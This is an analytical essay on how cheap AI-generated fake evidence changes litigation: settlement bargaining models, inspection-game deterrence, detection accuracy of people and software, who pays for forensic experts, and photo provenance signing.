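The result is similar when the claimant makes the demand, as in Reinganum and Wilde's model. To avoid a trial, a defendant would pay up to $110,000 if the recording were known to be real and up to $50,000 if it were known to be fake. If defendants agreed to every demand for $110,000, everyone with a fake would make one, so they agree only 40% of the time. Someone with a fake who demands $110,000 gets it 40% of the time and otherwise faces a trial worth $10,000. That averages $50,000, which they could get for certain by demanding $50,000. Claimants with fakes gain nothing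 by demanding more, so they ask for $50,000 and settle, while those with genuine recordings ask for $110,000 and go to trial 60% of the time.

The 40% comes from dividing the parties' combined trial costs by the sum of those costs and the difference between the two expected awards:

40,000 / (40,000 + 60,000) = 0.4

Cheaper litigation sends more honest claimants to trial. If AI halves legal costs, defendants accept the higher demand only 25% of the time. If both sides need $15,000 experts, defendants accept it about 54% of the time. Better detection also leads to more trials. Claimants with fakes gain more by settling when a trial is likely to expose the fake, so defendants have to refuse more high demands to deter these claimants from posing as honest ones. If trials exposed only one fake in three, a claimant with a fake would win 60% of the time, and defendants would accept the higher demand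 about 57% of the time.

Honest claimants average $86,000 in this example, but they could get $110,000 if the defendant knew the recording was real. A claimant who could prove that for $15,000 before making a demand would do so and come out $9,000 ahead. In work by Farmer and Pecorino, described in Daughety and Reinganum's survey, which side wants disclosure depends on which side makes the offer. When the defendant makes the offer, claimants with strong cases get no more than a trial would give them, so they will not pay to prove anything. The defendant then gains from checking, if the price is low enough.

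### Fakes that no court ever tests

Fabricated evidence may win a settlement even if it would certainly fail at trial. Bebchuk's *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (1987) models plaintiffs who will drop the case if the defendant refuses to pay. A defendant who knew this would offer nothing, but one who cannot tell these plaintiffs from those who will go to trial may pay them all.

Suppose every fake recording would fail at trial, so anyone holding one drops the claim if the defendant refuses to settle. Suppose also that a fifth of recordings are fake, and that the defendant can offer every claimant either $70,000 or nothing. If it offers nothing, the claimants with fakes drop out, but it faces a trial costing $110,000 against each of the other 80%, or $88,000 per claimant on average. Paying everyone $70,000 is cheaper, so claimants with fakes are paid too. In this example, that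 holds as long as fewer than about 36% of recordings are fake.

Higher trial costs make such fakes more likely to succeed. If each side also needed a $15,000 expert, a claimant with a genuine recording would settle for $55,000, and a trial would cost the defendant $125,000. The defendant would rather settle with every claimant as long as fakes made up less than 56% of recordings. Even experts who could expose every fake would not discourage fakes here, because the defendant would settle to avoid paying for an expert.

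Honest claimants bear part of the cost. Suppose 60% of genuine recordings are clear, with a probability p of winning at trial of 0.9, and the other 40% are ambiguous, with p at 0.5, and the defendant can't tell which is which. If no recordings were fake, the defendant would do best to offer everyone $70,000, and nobody would go to trial. If a fifth are fake, the defendant does best to offer $30,000. Claimants with fakes accept it, and so do those with ambiguous recordings, who each get $40,000 less than they would have without the fakes. Those with clear recordings, who make up 48% of all claimants, go to trial. Bebchuk proves more generally that plaintiffs who would never go to trial lower the offers to everyone else and cause more of the others to go to court.

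A claimant may be able to extract money even from a defendant who knows that the recording is fake. In a model by Rosenberg and Shavell that Thompson adapts, a plaintiff files a worthless claim cheaply, and a defendant who does not respond loses by default. The plaintiff will drop the case as soon as the defendant hires a lawyer, so the defendant will pay up to the cost of hiring one to settle. AI makes both filing and defending cheaper. Thompson finds that worthless suits become more common if filing costs fall faster than defense costs, and less common if they fall more slowly.

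Fabrication lowers the plaintiff's costs and can raise the defendant's. A fake phone call costs about 40 cents, and if the rules leave the opponent to discredit a recording, the defendant may have to pay $15,000 for an expert. Bebchuk accepted that a model based on this difference in costs might fit many suits but thought it unlikely to explain all of them, because defendants often have to spend very little before the plaintiff spends anything. Needing an expert's report early in the case would be an exception. The model also omits that a large company expecting many such claims may refuse to pay any of them in order to discourage the rest.

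Cheap preparation also encourages bluffing. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Choné and Linnemer in which plaintiffs can spend money to strengthen their cases before settlement talks begin, and the defendant sees this spending. Plaintiffs with strong cases always spend the money, and some with weak cases do too, hoping to pass for strong. The share who bluff rises as preparation gets cheaper and as trials get more expensive for the defendant. AI lowers the cost of preparation, and expert fees raise the defendant's trial costs.

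### A high settlement rate with unfair terms

The settlement rate is a poor measure of whether the right people are being paid, as the example with a p of 0.9 for genuine recordings and 0.3 for fakes shows. Courts often treat settlement as a success because it saves everyone the cost of a trial.

| Situation | Claimants who go to trial | Average result, genuine recording | Average result, fake | Difference |
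|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth are fake, and trials cannot detect them | 0% | $74,000 | $74,000 | $0 |
| A fifth are fake, trials expose two in three, defendant makes the offer | 0% | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Half are fake, trials expose two in three, defendant makes the offer | 50% | $70,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| A fifth are fake, trials expose two in three, claimant makes the demand | 48% | $86,000 | $50,000 | $36,000 |

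In the two situations where everybody settles, a fake is worth as much as a genuine recording. The payments differ only when many claimants go to trial, because the threat of trial makes people with fakes accept less. Each of those trials costs the parties $40,000 between them, and only claimants with genuine recordings go through them. The results are after trial costs, and the first row assumes that the parties split the savings evenly.

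Lending to plaintiffs could also produce settlements that don't distinguish between them. Daughety and Reinganum's survey includes their own model, in which a lender advances money to a plaintiff, who repays it only from the proceeds of the case. The best contract for lender and plaintiff sets the repayment so high that the plaintiff would keep nothing from a trial, however strong the case. Plaintiffs then have no reason to reveal the strength of their cases by asking for more or less, so they all make the same demand, and the defendant always accepts it. The plaintiffs in the model differ in how badly they were hurt. If they differed instead in whether their recordings were real, every dispute would settle under the same contract, and plaintiffs with fake recordings would receive as much as those with real ones, unless the lender checked the recordings before advancing the money.

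### What court records show about cheaper litigation

Nobody appears to have published data on how fabricated evidence affects settlement. Most settlements are private, and people who won one with a fake have no reason to admit it. Courts have also caught too few fakes to support a comparison. The National Center for State Courts describes the California case of the fake witness video as apparently one of the first in which a judge detected a deepfake offered as genuine. The closest evidence concerns legal documents, which AI has also made cheap to write.

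Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with at least one party who had no lawyer stayed near 11% until 2022 and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Plaintiffs account for the rise. About 19,700 a year sued without a lawyer between 2015 and 2022, and more than 39,000 did in 2025, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. The growth came mostly in cases where drafting the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was little change in patent and securities cases.

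The extra cases have not slowed the courts down yet. Cases in which one side has no lawyer are about as likely to end within 180 days as they were before the pandemic. Among those that ended in that time, the share that settled rose from roughly 20% to 23%, the share that judges dismissed rose from about 60% to 63%, and the side without a lawyer still won less than 1%. Shah and Levy conclude that the mix of outcomes is broadly stable. Settlements still more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, because there were many more cases. These figures don't support Thompson's prediction of more trials, but they barely count against it, since few cases reach trial within six months.

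The number of docket entries did rise. By the spring of 2025, cases without lawyers generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose by 23%.

This bears on the claim that AI will make trials cheaper. If AI halved the cost of each filing but lawyers made 23% more of them, the cost of a case would fall by about 38% instead of 50%. The $100,000 dispute would then have a range of $37,700 to $62,300, rather than $40,000 to $60,000. (That treats every docket entry as equally expensive, which is crude.)

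Some of the extra filings are of little use to anyone. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a man named Sauve who used ChatGPT and Claude to file a new complaint with 50 additional filings attached. Court staff had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much of the increase in filings to AI. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while household debt was growing. People who fall behind on their bills get sued and cannot afford lawyers, which could explain why the increase is in cases such as foreclosure. The response adds that federal agencies cut back on enforcement in 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases, and it objects to describing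 people without lawyers as a burden on the courts.

The argument about debt has a weakness, because the increase was among plaintiffs, not defendants. But Shah and Levy have no comparison group unaffected by AI, so they cannot rule out the economic explanation, and they explicitly do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary civil cases with prisoner petitions across 89 federal districts. By 2025, the share of people representing themselves had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after an adjustment for the earlier trend. This is stronger evidence against the objection that filings were already climbing than against the one about hardship, since prisoners do not face foreclosures and credit card bills in the way that other people do.

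The other dispute is over how to tell whether AI wrote a complaint. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law replies that such detectors are unreliable and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for theirs did not include legal text. But the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed between 2019 and 2022, so it rarely mistakes human-written complaints for AI-written ones. That result partly answers the criticism. Georgetown Law also describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from people without lawyers, but Shah and Levy sampled complaints of every kind, so the 18% reflects AI use among filers in general, including law firms.

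*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson 2026) comes closest to showing what AI does for the people who use it. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers, in two large categories of federal case, for features typical of AI writing, such as uniform sentence length. Complaints flagged for these features cited more law. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. These figures leave out settlements. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won no more often than the others, but too few plaintiffs won for the comparison to mean much.

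Better drafting, then, did not get weak claims past judges, but a fake recording might. A judge can often tell from a complaint that it has no legal basis, however polished the writing is, but a complaint supported by a convincing fake may look sound.

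## Whether checking can deter fabrication, and who pays for it

A fabricated photograph can look genuine until somebody tests it, but testing costs money, misses some fakes and sometimes identifies genuine items as fake. Whether testing deters fabrication depends on how those costs and errors compare with what someone can gain by using a fake.

### The inspection game

Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify each other's compliance with arms treaties. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the field from arms control to tax audits and policing. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. A party who might fabricate evidence and an opponent who might test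 it are in much the same position.

Let G be the gain from a fake that nobody detects, c the cost of making it, and S the sanction if a check exposes it. Let k be the verification cost and d the chance that a check catches a fake. If the opponent checks a share q of the items it receives, a fake fails with probability qd. The fabricator gains G if the fake succeeds, loses S if it fails, and pays c either way, for an average of

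(1 − qd) × G − qd × S − c

Fabrication stops paying when this falls to zero, which happens when

qd  ≥  (G − c) / (G + S)

The opponent looks at the other side of the problem. Let x be the share of fakes among the items that parties submit. A check saves the opponent G only if the item is fake and the check catches it, so the average saving is xdG. If that is less than k, the opponent does better not to check, and fabrication pays again. If it is more than k, the opponent checks everything, and fabrication stops paying as long as d is high enough. Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour only when the two are equal, so the share of fakes settles at

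x  =  k / (dG)

Suppose G is $50,000, the amount a fake yields in the $100,000 dispute once everyone has one. Suppose also that S is $25,000 and a check costs $5,000.

| Cost of faking | Chance a check catches a fake | Sanction | Checking rate that deters | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.8 | $25,000 | 50% | 12.5% |
| $400 | 0.8 | $25,000 | 82.7% | 12.5% |
| $0 | 0.8 | $25,000 | 83.3% | 12.5% |
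| $0 | 0.8 | $100,000 | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| $0 | 0.95 | $25,000 | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| $0 | 0.6 | $25,000 | Over 100% | Checking cannot deter |

Cutting the cost of a fake from $20,000 to nothing raises the necessary checking rate from 50% to 83% but leaves the share of fakes at one in eight. Most of the rise in checking occurs by the time a fake costs $400. A further thousandfold drop, to 40 cents, adds less than one percentage point.

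Lowering the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.6 weakens deterrence far more. Even if the opponent checks every item, a fake that is free to make succeeds 40% of the time and earns the fabricator $5,000 on average. Raising the sanction to about $33,300 would remove that profit. Once faking is cheap, deterrence depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

The fall in the price of faking doesn't make the opponent worse off either. An opponent who gains nothing on average by checking loses as much as one who never checks, which is 12.5% of $50,000, or $6,250 per item. When faking costs $20,000, that loss is made up of $2,500 spent on checks and $3,750 lost to fabricators. When faking is free, it is $4,167 spent on checks and $2,083 lost to fabricators.

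The sanction does not change the share of fakes in the table. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with applying this result to crime, where a harsher penalty leaves the crime rate unchanged and lets the police inspect less. But in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version, the inspector keeps the fine and so has a reason to inspect. If the opponent in the $100,000 dispute received the $25,000 sanction, checks would be worth paying for until the share of fakes fell to 8.3%.

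### Where the assumptions give way

The gain from a fake, G, depends on how many other fakes there are. If one recording in eight is a fake, a claimant with a recording settles for about $80,000. With G at that level, the opponent has to check 95% of items to deter fabrication but also has more reason to check, and the share of fakes stabilizes at about 8%.

The game also assumes that enough people are willing to fabricate. In the running example of 100 claimants, 50 have genuine recordings, so if fakes make up 12.5% of recordings, about 7 of the other 50 claimants have made one. If conscience or fear holds back all but three, fakes make up less than 6% of recordings, a check isn't worth its $5,000 cost, and all three succeed. A fall in the price of faking then matters a good deal because it can draw in more people, and it stops mattering only when fakes are common enough to provoke checks.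 Few challenges in court are therefore consistent with a small but steady number of successful fakes.

Some opponents know which items are fake. A defendant who never made the threatening call in a recording will check that recording and no others, so every fake gets checked, and a check is worth up to dG, or $40,000. Fabrication is then unprofitable even when fakes are free, as long as d is at least two-thirds. The game is a better model of cases where the opponent has no first-hand knowledge.

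An opponent who could commit to checking 84% of items, whatever the current share of fakes, would deter fabrication for about $4,200 per item instead of losing $6,250. A company with thousands of disputes might manage this, but a defendant in a single lawsuit won't, because the benefit of deterrence goes to whoever is sued next.

Real people also don't calculate equilibria. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy whoever around them is doing better. In the simulations, crime is low when penalties are heavy or when they are light and close to the gain from the crime, and it is highest when penalties are in between. When inspectors are very scarce, neither the penalty nor the gain matters, and the outcome depends on the initial crime rate. If that rate is too low for inspecting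 to be worthwhile, inspectors stop inspecting and everyone ends up a criminal, but if it is higher, crime dies out.

The first of those outcomes is uncomfortable because courts have few forensic examiners and probably receive few fakes. But the simulation leaves out conscience, and people can copy a successful fabricator only if they hear about the success.

Cheap faking can also reduce d. A fabricator with access to the detector that the opponent will use can make several versions and submit one that passes. If the detector catches 60% of fakes and its errors are independent across versions, five versions give a 92% chance that at least one passes. The errors won't be fully independent in practice, and this doesn't work against an examiner who inspects the phone itself. Still, the last fall in price is harmless only when fabricators can't try their fakes against the test beforehand.

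### How often people catch fakes

Untrained people are bad at telling real material from fakes. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, in which non-experts judged 55.5% of items correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Practice helps a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged the same kind of video twice, with corrections in between, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. Their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy throughout. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports somewhat better results for video. Viewers recognised 79% of real clips and 72% of fakes, but were equally confident in their judgments of each.

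*Can You Trust What You See?*, from June 2026, is the most relevant test for everyday disputes. Its researchers collected 200 authentic photographs of the sort people send to insurers and small-claims courts, in ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators recreated the scene from the description, producing 1,200 fakes. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged 10 real and 10 fake images.

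They were right 64.8% of the time, catching 65.4% of the fakes and wrongly rejecting 35.8% of the real photographs. Taking longer didn't help. The slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the fastest fifth.

Detection depended much more on the generator than on the kind of evidence. People caught 93% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. A fabricator will choose the generator that works best, so the average across generators overestimates d.

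Participants in the experiment had an advantage over most people who receive a photograph, because they knew that some of the images were fake. But unlike people in a real dispute, they couldn't zoom in, ask questions or look at any other evidence.

### How often software catches fakes

The same study gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models from late 2025. None of them called a real photograph fake in 800 attempts. On average, they caught 44% of the fakes, and 5.9% of those made with Gemini 3 Pro Image. The models were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 out of 7, and 29% when it gave a 7.

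Asking several models adds little, because they make the same mistakes. All four models missed 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if they had the same average miss rate but made independent errors. People's errors overlap less with the models' errors. All four models classified a synthetic photograph of burnt toast plated with fresh diced tomatoes as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's explanation cited natural-looking textures, lighting and small imperfections. A human participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Even so, people and models were both wrong on the same 15.2% of images, and no procedure that relies on looking at the picture would correct those errors.

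Newer models do better, though partly for reasons that won't carry over to private disputes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed proof of some event, and on 638 genuine photographs. Eight general-purpose models caught 52% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the photographs. The best overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

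Some of that success came from information in the news. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Models have no such information about a particular tenant's kitchen ceiling. They also relied on captions and watermarks, which a litigant can crop out. On the 126 fakes that Yu and colleagues cropped, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by 13 percentage points, and GPT-5.6's fell from 62% to 34%.

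Small edits were even harder to detect. A Chinese newspaper reported that someone had claimed a fire hazard was removed and offered as proof a photograph from which AI had erased two parked vehicles. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original photograph and rejected the edited one.

Specialist detectors, trained only to spot fakes, perform far better in the laboratory than outside it. Yu and colleagues' ten visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. One of them had averaged 95% on earlier benchmarks but scored 61% on this one, counting errors on fakes and photographs equally. *REALIS* (2026) reports a detector that scored 97% on a standard test set and 44% on distorted images made by experts, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

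Commercial detectors vary widely in how many fakes they catch. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 100 deliberately difficult images. Neural Defend caught 77 of the 78 fakes it classified and Reality Defender caught 84%, but the other three caught between 25% and 35%. Neural Defend also flagged three of the 21 genuine photographs, a sample so small that its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 35%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that in an earlier test, on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

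Evidence conflicts on how well software detects fake speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a detector scored 94.5% on clips from 138 voice-generation systems, compared with less than 72% for human listeners, but it scored below 85% on two of the newer kinds of generator. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 free detectors scored between 48% and 63% on another test. That paper promotes a rival product, but it offers a plausible explanation for the low scores, which is that most of the free detectors were trained on fakes made with software from 2018 or earlier.

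| Who or what does the checking | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Sanction that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers, photographs from all six generators | 65.4% | 35.8% | $26,500 |
| Untrained viewers, photographs from the hardest generator | 48.5% | 35.8% | $53,100 |
| Four AI models from 2025, hardest generator | 5.9% | 0% | $797,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, images from the internet | 60.0% | 1.6% | $33,300 |
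| Ten visual detectors, images from the internet | 27.6% | 11.6% | $131,000 |
| Neural Defend, 100 difficult images | 98.7% | 14.3% | $650 |
| Untrained listeners, speech in 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | $20,200 |

The last column assumes that G is $50,000, faking is free and the opponent checks every item. The rows come from different tests, so they show the range of possible values but can't be used to rank the checkers.

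### What a forensic examiner adds

None of these figures measures how well a forensic examiner hired by a litigant detects fakes. An examiner can ask for the phone, look for the original file and compare it with the records of the app that supposedly made it. That should catch many fakes that look or sound perfect. However, hardly anybody has tested voice comparison specialists on modern fakes in conditions like their casework, according to *Same Speaker, Not Human*. The paper adds that a recording may contain only one synthetic sentence. A method that scores the whole recording can then miss the fake sentence because it averages it with the real ones. The value of 0.8 for d is therefore a guess, and the deterrent effect of checking depends on it.

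The result of a check also has to be admissible in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, American federal judges consider a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony based on it. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools could fail that test without thorough independent validation, which vendors' trade secrets hinder. If an expert's method catches 90% of fakes but judges exclude the result 30% of the time, d is 0.63, which is too low to deter fakes that cost nothing to make in the $100,000 dispute.

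Well-funded parties can miss fakes too. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (Matthewman, 2026) describes a reported Texas case in which an informant gave federal prosecutors fake audiovisual evidence. A grand jury indicted an innocent person, and neither the prosecution nor the defence noticed the fake. It came to light only when the informant pleaded guilty.

### What an expert costs

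Forensic experts charge from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand dollars for a project, and much more in prominent cases, according to an ABA Journal column that NAPCO reprinted. Rebecca Delfino writes in Law360 that the cost can reach tens of thousands of dollars. Neither gives survey data, and the two ranges probably describe different jobs. Reading a file's metadata takes an hour or two, while an expert who writes a report, gives a deposition and testifies may spend a week on the case.

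In the inspection game, with d at 0.8 and G at $50,000, the share of fakes settles at about 1% if a check costs $500 and at 37.5% if it costs $15,000. In the running example, fakes can never make up more than half of all recordings, because 50 claimants have genuine ones. A check that costs more than $20,000 is therefore never worth buying, and the other 50 claimants can all fabricate safely. In a $10,000 dispute, where the gain is a tenth as large, the limit is $2,000, which rules out most experts.

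Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between the costs of production and verification to widen, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing things with AI while human time limits how far the cost of verifying them can fall. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, say that even computer scientists find it almost impossible to tell authentic content from fake. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe faking as cheaper than thorough authentication and treat detection as one defence among several.

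Catalini and colleagues' argument applies more to an examiner's hours than to software. Running an AI model on a photograph costs almost nothing, so the opponent can afford to do it every time. But a free check with a d of 0.6 still doesn't deter fabrication.

### Who pays for it

Delfino explains why it is hard to change the American practice of each side paying for its own experts. Few of the laws that let a winner recover legal fees cover expert witnesses, and in *Crawford Fitting* (1987) the Supreme Court limited recovery to small attendance and travel payments unless Congress provides otherwise. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but the parties typically split the bill, and courts rarely excuse either side for hardship. Lawyers who work for a share of the award and investors who fund lawsuits mostly don't pay for forensic tests, and legal aid organisations may not have the money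 for them.

Delfino told the ABA Journal column that the government should pay in criminal cases when a defendant says that a prosecution video is fake, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. Whether the government does pay depends on its resources. Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania mother whom police accused in 2021 of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, could not afford to have the files examined. A private firm analysed them for free after the case attracted press attention. The column leaves open who would pay to examine a photograph of bruises in family court, where many people have no lawyer.

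ABA Journal also quotes Judge Xavier Rodriguez's warning that "everybody will have to expert up", even for an average employment discrimination case. In the game, this is the outcome where opponents check 83% of what they receive.

Delfino (2025) proposes a different way to allocate the cost in *Pay-to-Play* and summarises it for Law360. Whoever introduces a deepfake, or alleges that an item is one, would presumptively pay for the forensic work at the start. A party who shows both financial hardship and a good-faith basis could ask the judge to shift the cost to the other side or appoint an expert at the court's expense.

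The half of the rule aimed at people who introduce deepfakes has little force against fabricators, since none of them will admit to it. The other half discourages baseless denials by making the denier pay, but the opponent still bears k, so the share of fakes in the inspection game doesn't change. The hardship exception is the part that would deter fabrication. An opponent who can get a free check will have every suspicious item examined, and fabricators who target opponents too poor to hire experts would lose that advantage.

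Making exposed fabricators reimburse the opponent for the check would help more broadly. The opponent would then save G + k by catching a fake, so the equilibrium share of fakes would be k / (d × (G + k)). With a $15,000 check, that is 29% instead of 37.5%. The opponent would still have to pay for the check up front, and the fabricator would need enough money to repay it.

### What happens to people whose fakes fail

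Judges have several ways to punish fabrication. Federal Rule 11 lets them sanction people who sign filings without a reasonable inquiry into the facts, and Matthewman cites rulings based on a court's inherent authority over its own cases. The California judge in *Mendones*, the case of the fake witness video, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently.

Dismissal costs a fabricator only what the claim was worth without the fake. In the running example, a claimant with no recording has a worthless claim, so S is zero. The condition for deterrence becomes qd ≥ 1, so only certain detection will deter. Dismissal is a real threat to someone with a decent claim who is tempted to improve it. A claimant who could settle for $30,000 honestly and $80,000 with a fake stands to gain $50,000 (G) and lose $30,000 (S).

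Fines deter only people who can pay them, and criminal penalties work only if a prosecutor pursues the case. Many fakes will also be exposed in private. If a defendant's expert shows during settlement talks that a recording is fake, the claimant can drop the case before any judge hears about it. If only one exposed fake in three leads to the $25,000 sanction, the average sanction per exposed fake is about $8,300, and a check would need to catch 86% of fakes that cost nothing to make in order to deter them.

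Under Rule 11, a judge can order a penalty paid to the court or, if the other side asks, payment of that side's legal expenses. Only payment to the other side gives it a financial reason to look for fakes and report them.

Judges are poorly placed to check evidence for fabrication. The *Mendones* court doubted several other exhibits but said it lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

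### What false alarms cost honest parties

Suppose a check wrongly flags a genuine item with probability a. An honest proponent whose item the check flags loses the payment, G, and may suffer the sanction too. Since the opponent checks a share q of items, the average loss is qa(G + S). At the checking rate that just deters fabrication, this becomes

(a / d) × (G − c)

The sanction drops out of the formula. A harsher one lets opponents check less often but hurts an honest proponent more when a check wrongly flags a genuine recording, and the two effects cancel. The cost of faking still matters. With a at 5% and d at 0.8, an honest proponent loses $1,875 on average when a fake costs $20,000 and $3,125 when it is free. Cheaper faking therefore makes honest people with genuine recordings worse off, even though it doesn't change the share of fakes or the opponent's losses.

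If judges excluded an item on an expert's word but imposed the sanction only on clear proof of intent, the average loss when fakes are free to make would fall to about $2,100. But judges would also sanction real fabricators less often.

Opponents don't pay for false alarms and may profit from them. When a check wrongly discredits a genuine recording, the opponent saves the whole $50,000. If a, the false-alarm rate, is 10%, checking a genuine recording saves the opponent $5,000 on average, which is what the check costs. The opponent would then break even by testing every recording, even if nobody ever fabricated one, while an honest proponent would lose $7,500 on average. A detector with more false alarms would therefore be worth more to a defendant than an accurate one. Judges could reduce this incentive by asking experts for their error rates on genuine items as well as on fakes.

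How much weight an accusation deserves depends heavily on the checker. If one item in eight is fake, only about 21% of the photographs that untrained viewers call fake really are. The figure is 50% for Neural Defend, taking its results on the 100 difficult images at face value, and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's figure is high because it rarely flags an image as fake, so it also misses two fakes in five.

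Checkers also reject some kinds of genuine evidence more often than others. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, people rejected 51% of genuine receipts but only 28% of genuine photographs of defective products. They often cited creases and warped edges, which are normal in thermal paper. A person with a genuine but crumpled receipt therefore runs a greater risk of being disbelieved than one with a genuine photograph of a cracked screen. A software detector's errors depend on the images used to train it. *SSAFE* (2026) trained a detector on different collections of images and tested it on genuine photographs, many of them from recent smartphones. The detector accepted 98% of them after training on one collection but 30% after training on another. A litigant who buys a detection report would have no easy way of knowing whether the detector behind it often rejects genuine photographs.

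Listeners appear to be growing more suspicious of genuine recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* compared 472 people tested in 2021 with 1,768 tested in 2026. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, at 73% and 71%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 73% to 64%, so listeners in 2026 called more than a third of genuine recordings fake. The speech samples differed between the two years, which may explain part of the drop. If the rest reflects a change in listeners, a claimant with a genuine recording of a phone call now has a harder time convincing an ordinary listener than in 2021, and that listener is no better at detecting a fake.

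## Securing proof before a dispute begins

Checking a recording after a dispute starts is expensive because AI has narrowed the cost gap between genuine evidence and fakes. Parties can widen that gap again by creating evidence earlier, in a form that nobody can produce later. Suppose a landlord photographs a flat when a tenant moves in on 1 March, using a phone that attaches a date the landlord cannot change. If they disagree about a damaged floor in December, neither can create a new photo with the March date. A forger would have had to make the fake on 1 March, before knowing what the dispute would be about.

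### How a provenance record works

Most provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google and Microsoft. A phone that follows the standard computes a short code, called a hash, from each new photo. The hash changes if anyone alters the file. The phone signs the hash, along with details such as the time and the type of camera, using a secret key in its security chip. A certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine device. The photo's file contains the hash, the details, the signature and the certificate.

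*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes Google's version, in which the Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG photo. The app uses each signing key only once, so nobody can link two photos to the same owner by comparing keys. A protected clock, separate from the one the user can reset, dates photos even when the phone is offline.

If someone edits a signed photo in Google Photos, the app adds a signed entry to the photo's record, describing the change. Several companies may sign the same photo, and Google lists the most recent first. To verify the photo later, software recomputes the hash and confirms that the certificate traces back to a trusted issuer. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), nobody can feasibly forge the record by computation alone. The check costs almost nothing, compared with $15,000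 for the expert in the earlier examples.

Apple (2026) argues that a photo should be signed before the phone's software processes it, because an attacker who controls the software could substitute other pixels. In an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the camera sensor signs the raw data. Apple's servers then turn this "digital negative" into a viewable image and sign that too. The phone collects a timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and another soon after each photo, so the photo must have been taken between the two. The owner keeps the signed image beside the ordinary photo, and comparing them reveals anything erased or added (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*).

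### What a signature leaves unproved

A signature does not show that the scene was real. A photo of someone lying beside a puddle gets the same valid signature whether the person slipped or lay down for the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), stresses that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

A forger can also point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake, an objection raised by Diamantis and colleagues. Apple runs a fraud check on the raw sensor data, but Gregory points out that Apple does not specify in its technical paper whether the check covers this trick. Specialist evidence-gathering apps have tested for it for some time.

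A forger also may not need to steal a key. Young and colleagues explain that most devices prevent copying of the key but do much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. The problem is worst on ordinary computers, whose owners can change any software, and much smaller on recent phones. This weakness matters more in lawsuits than in journalism because the device's owner is often the person with a reason to cheat.

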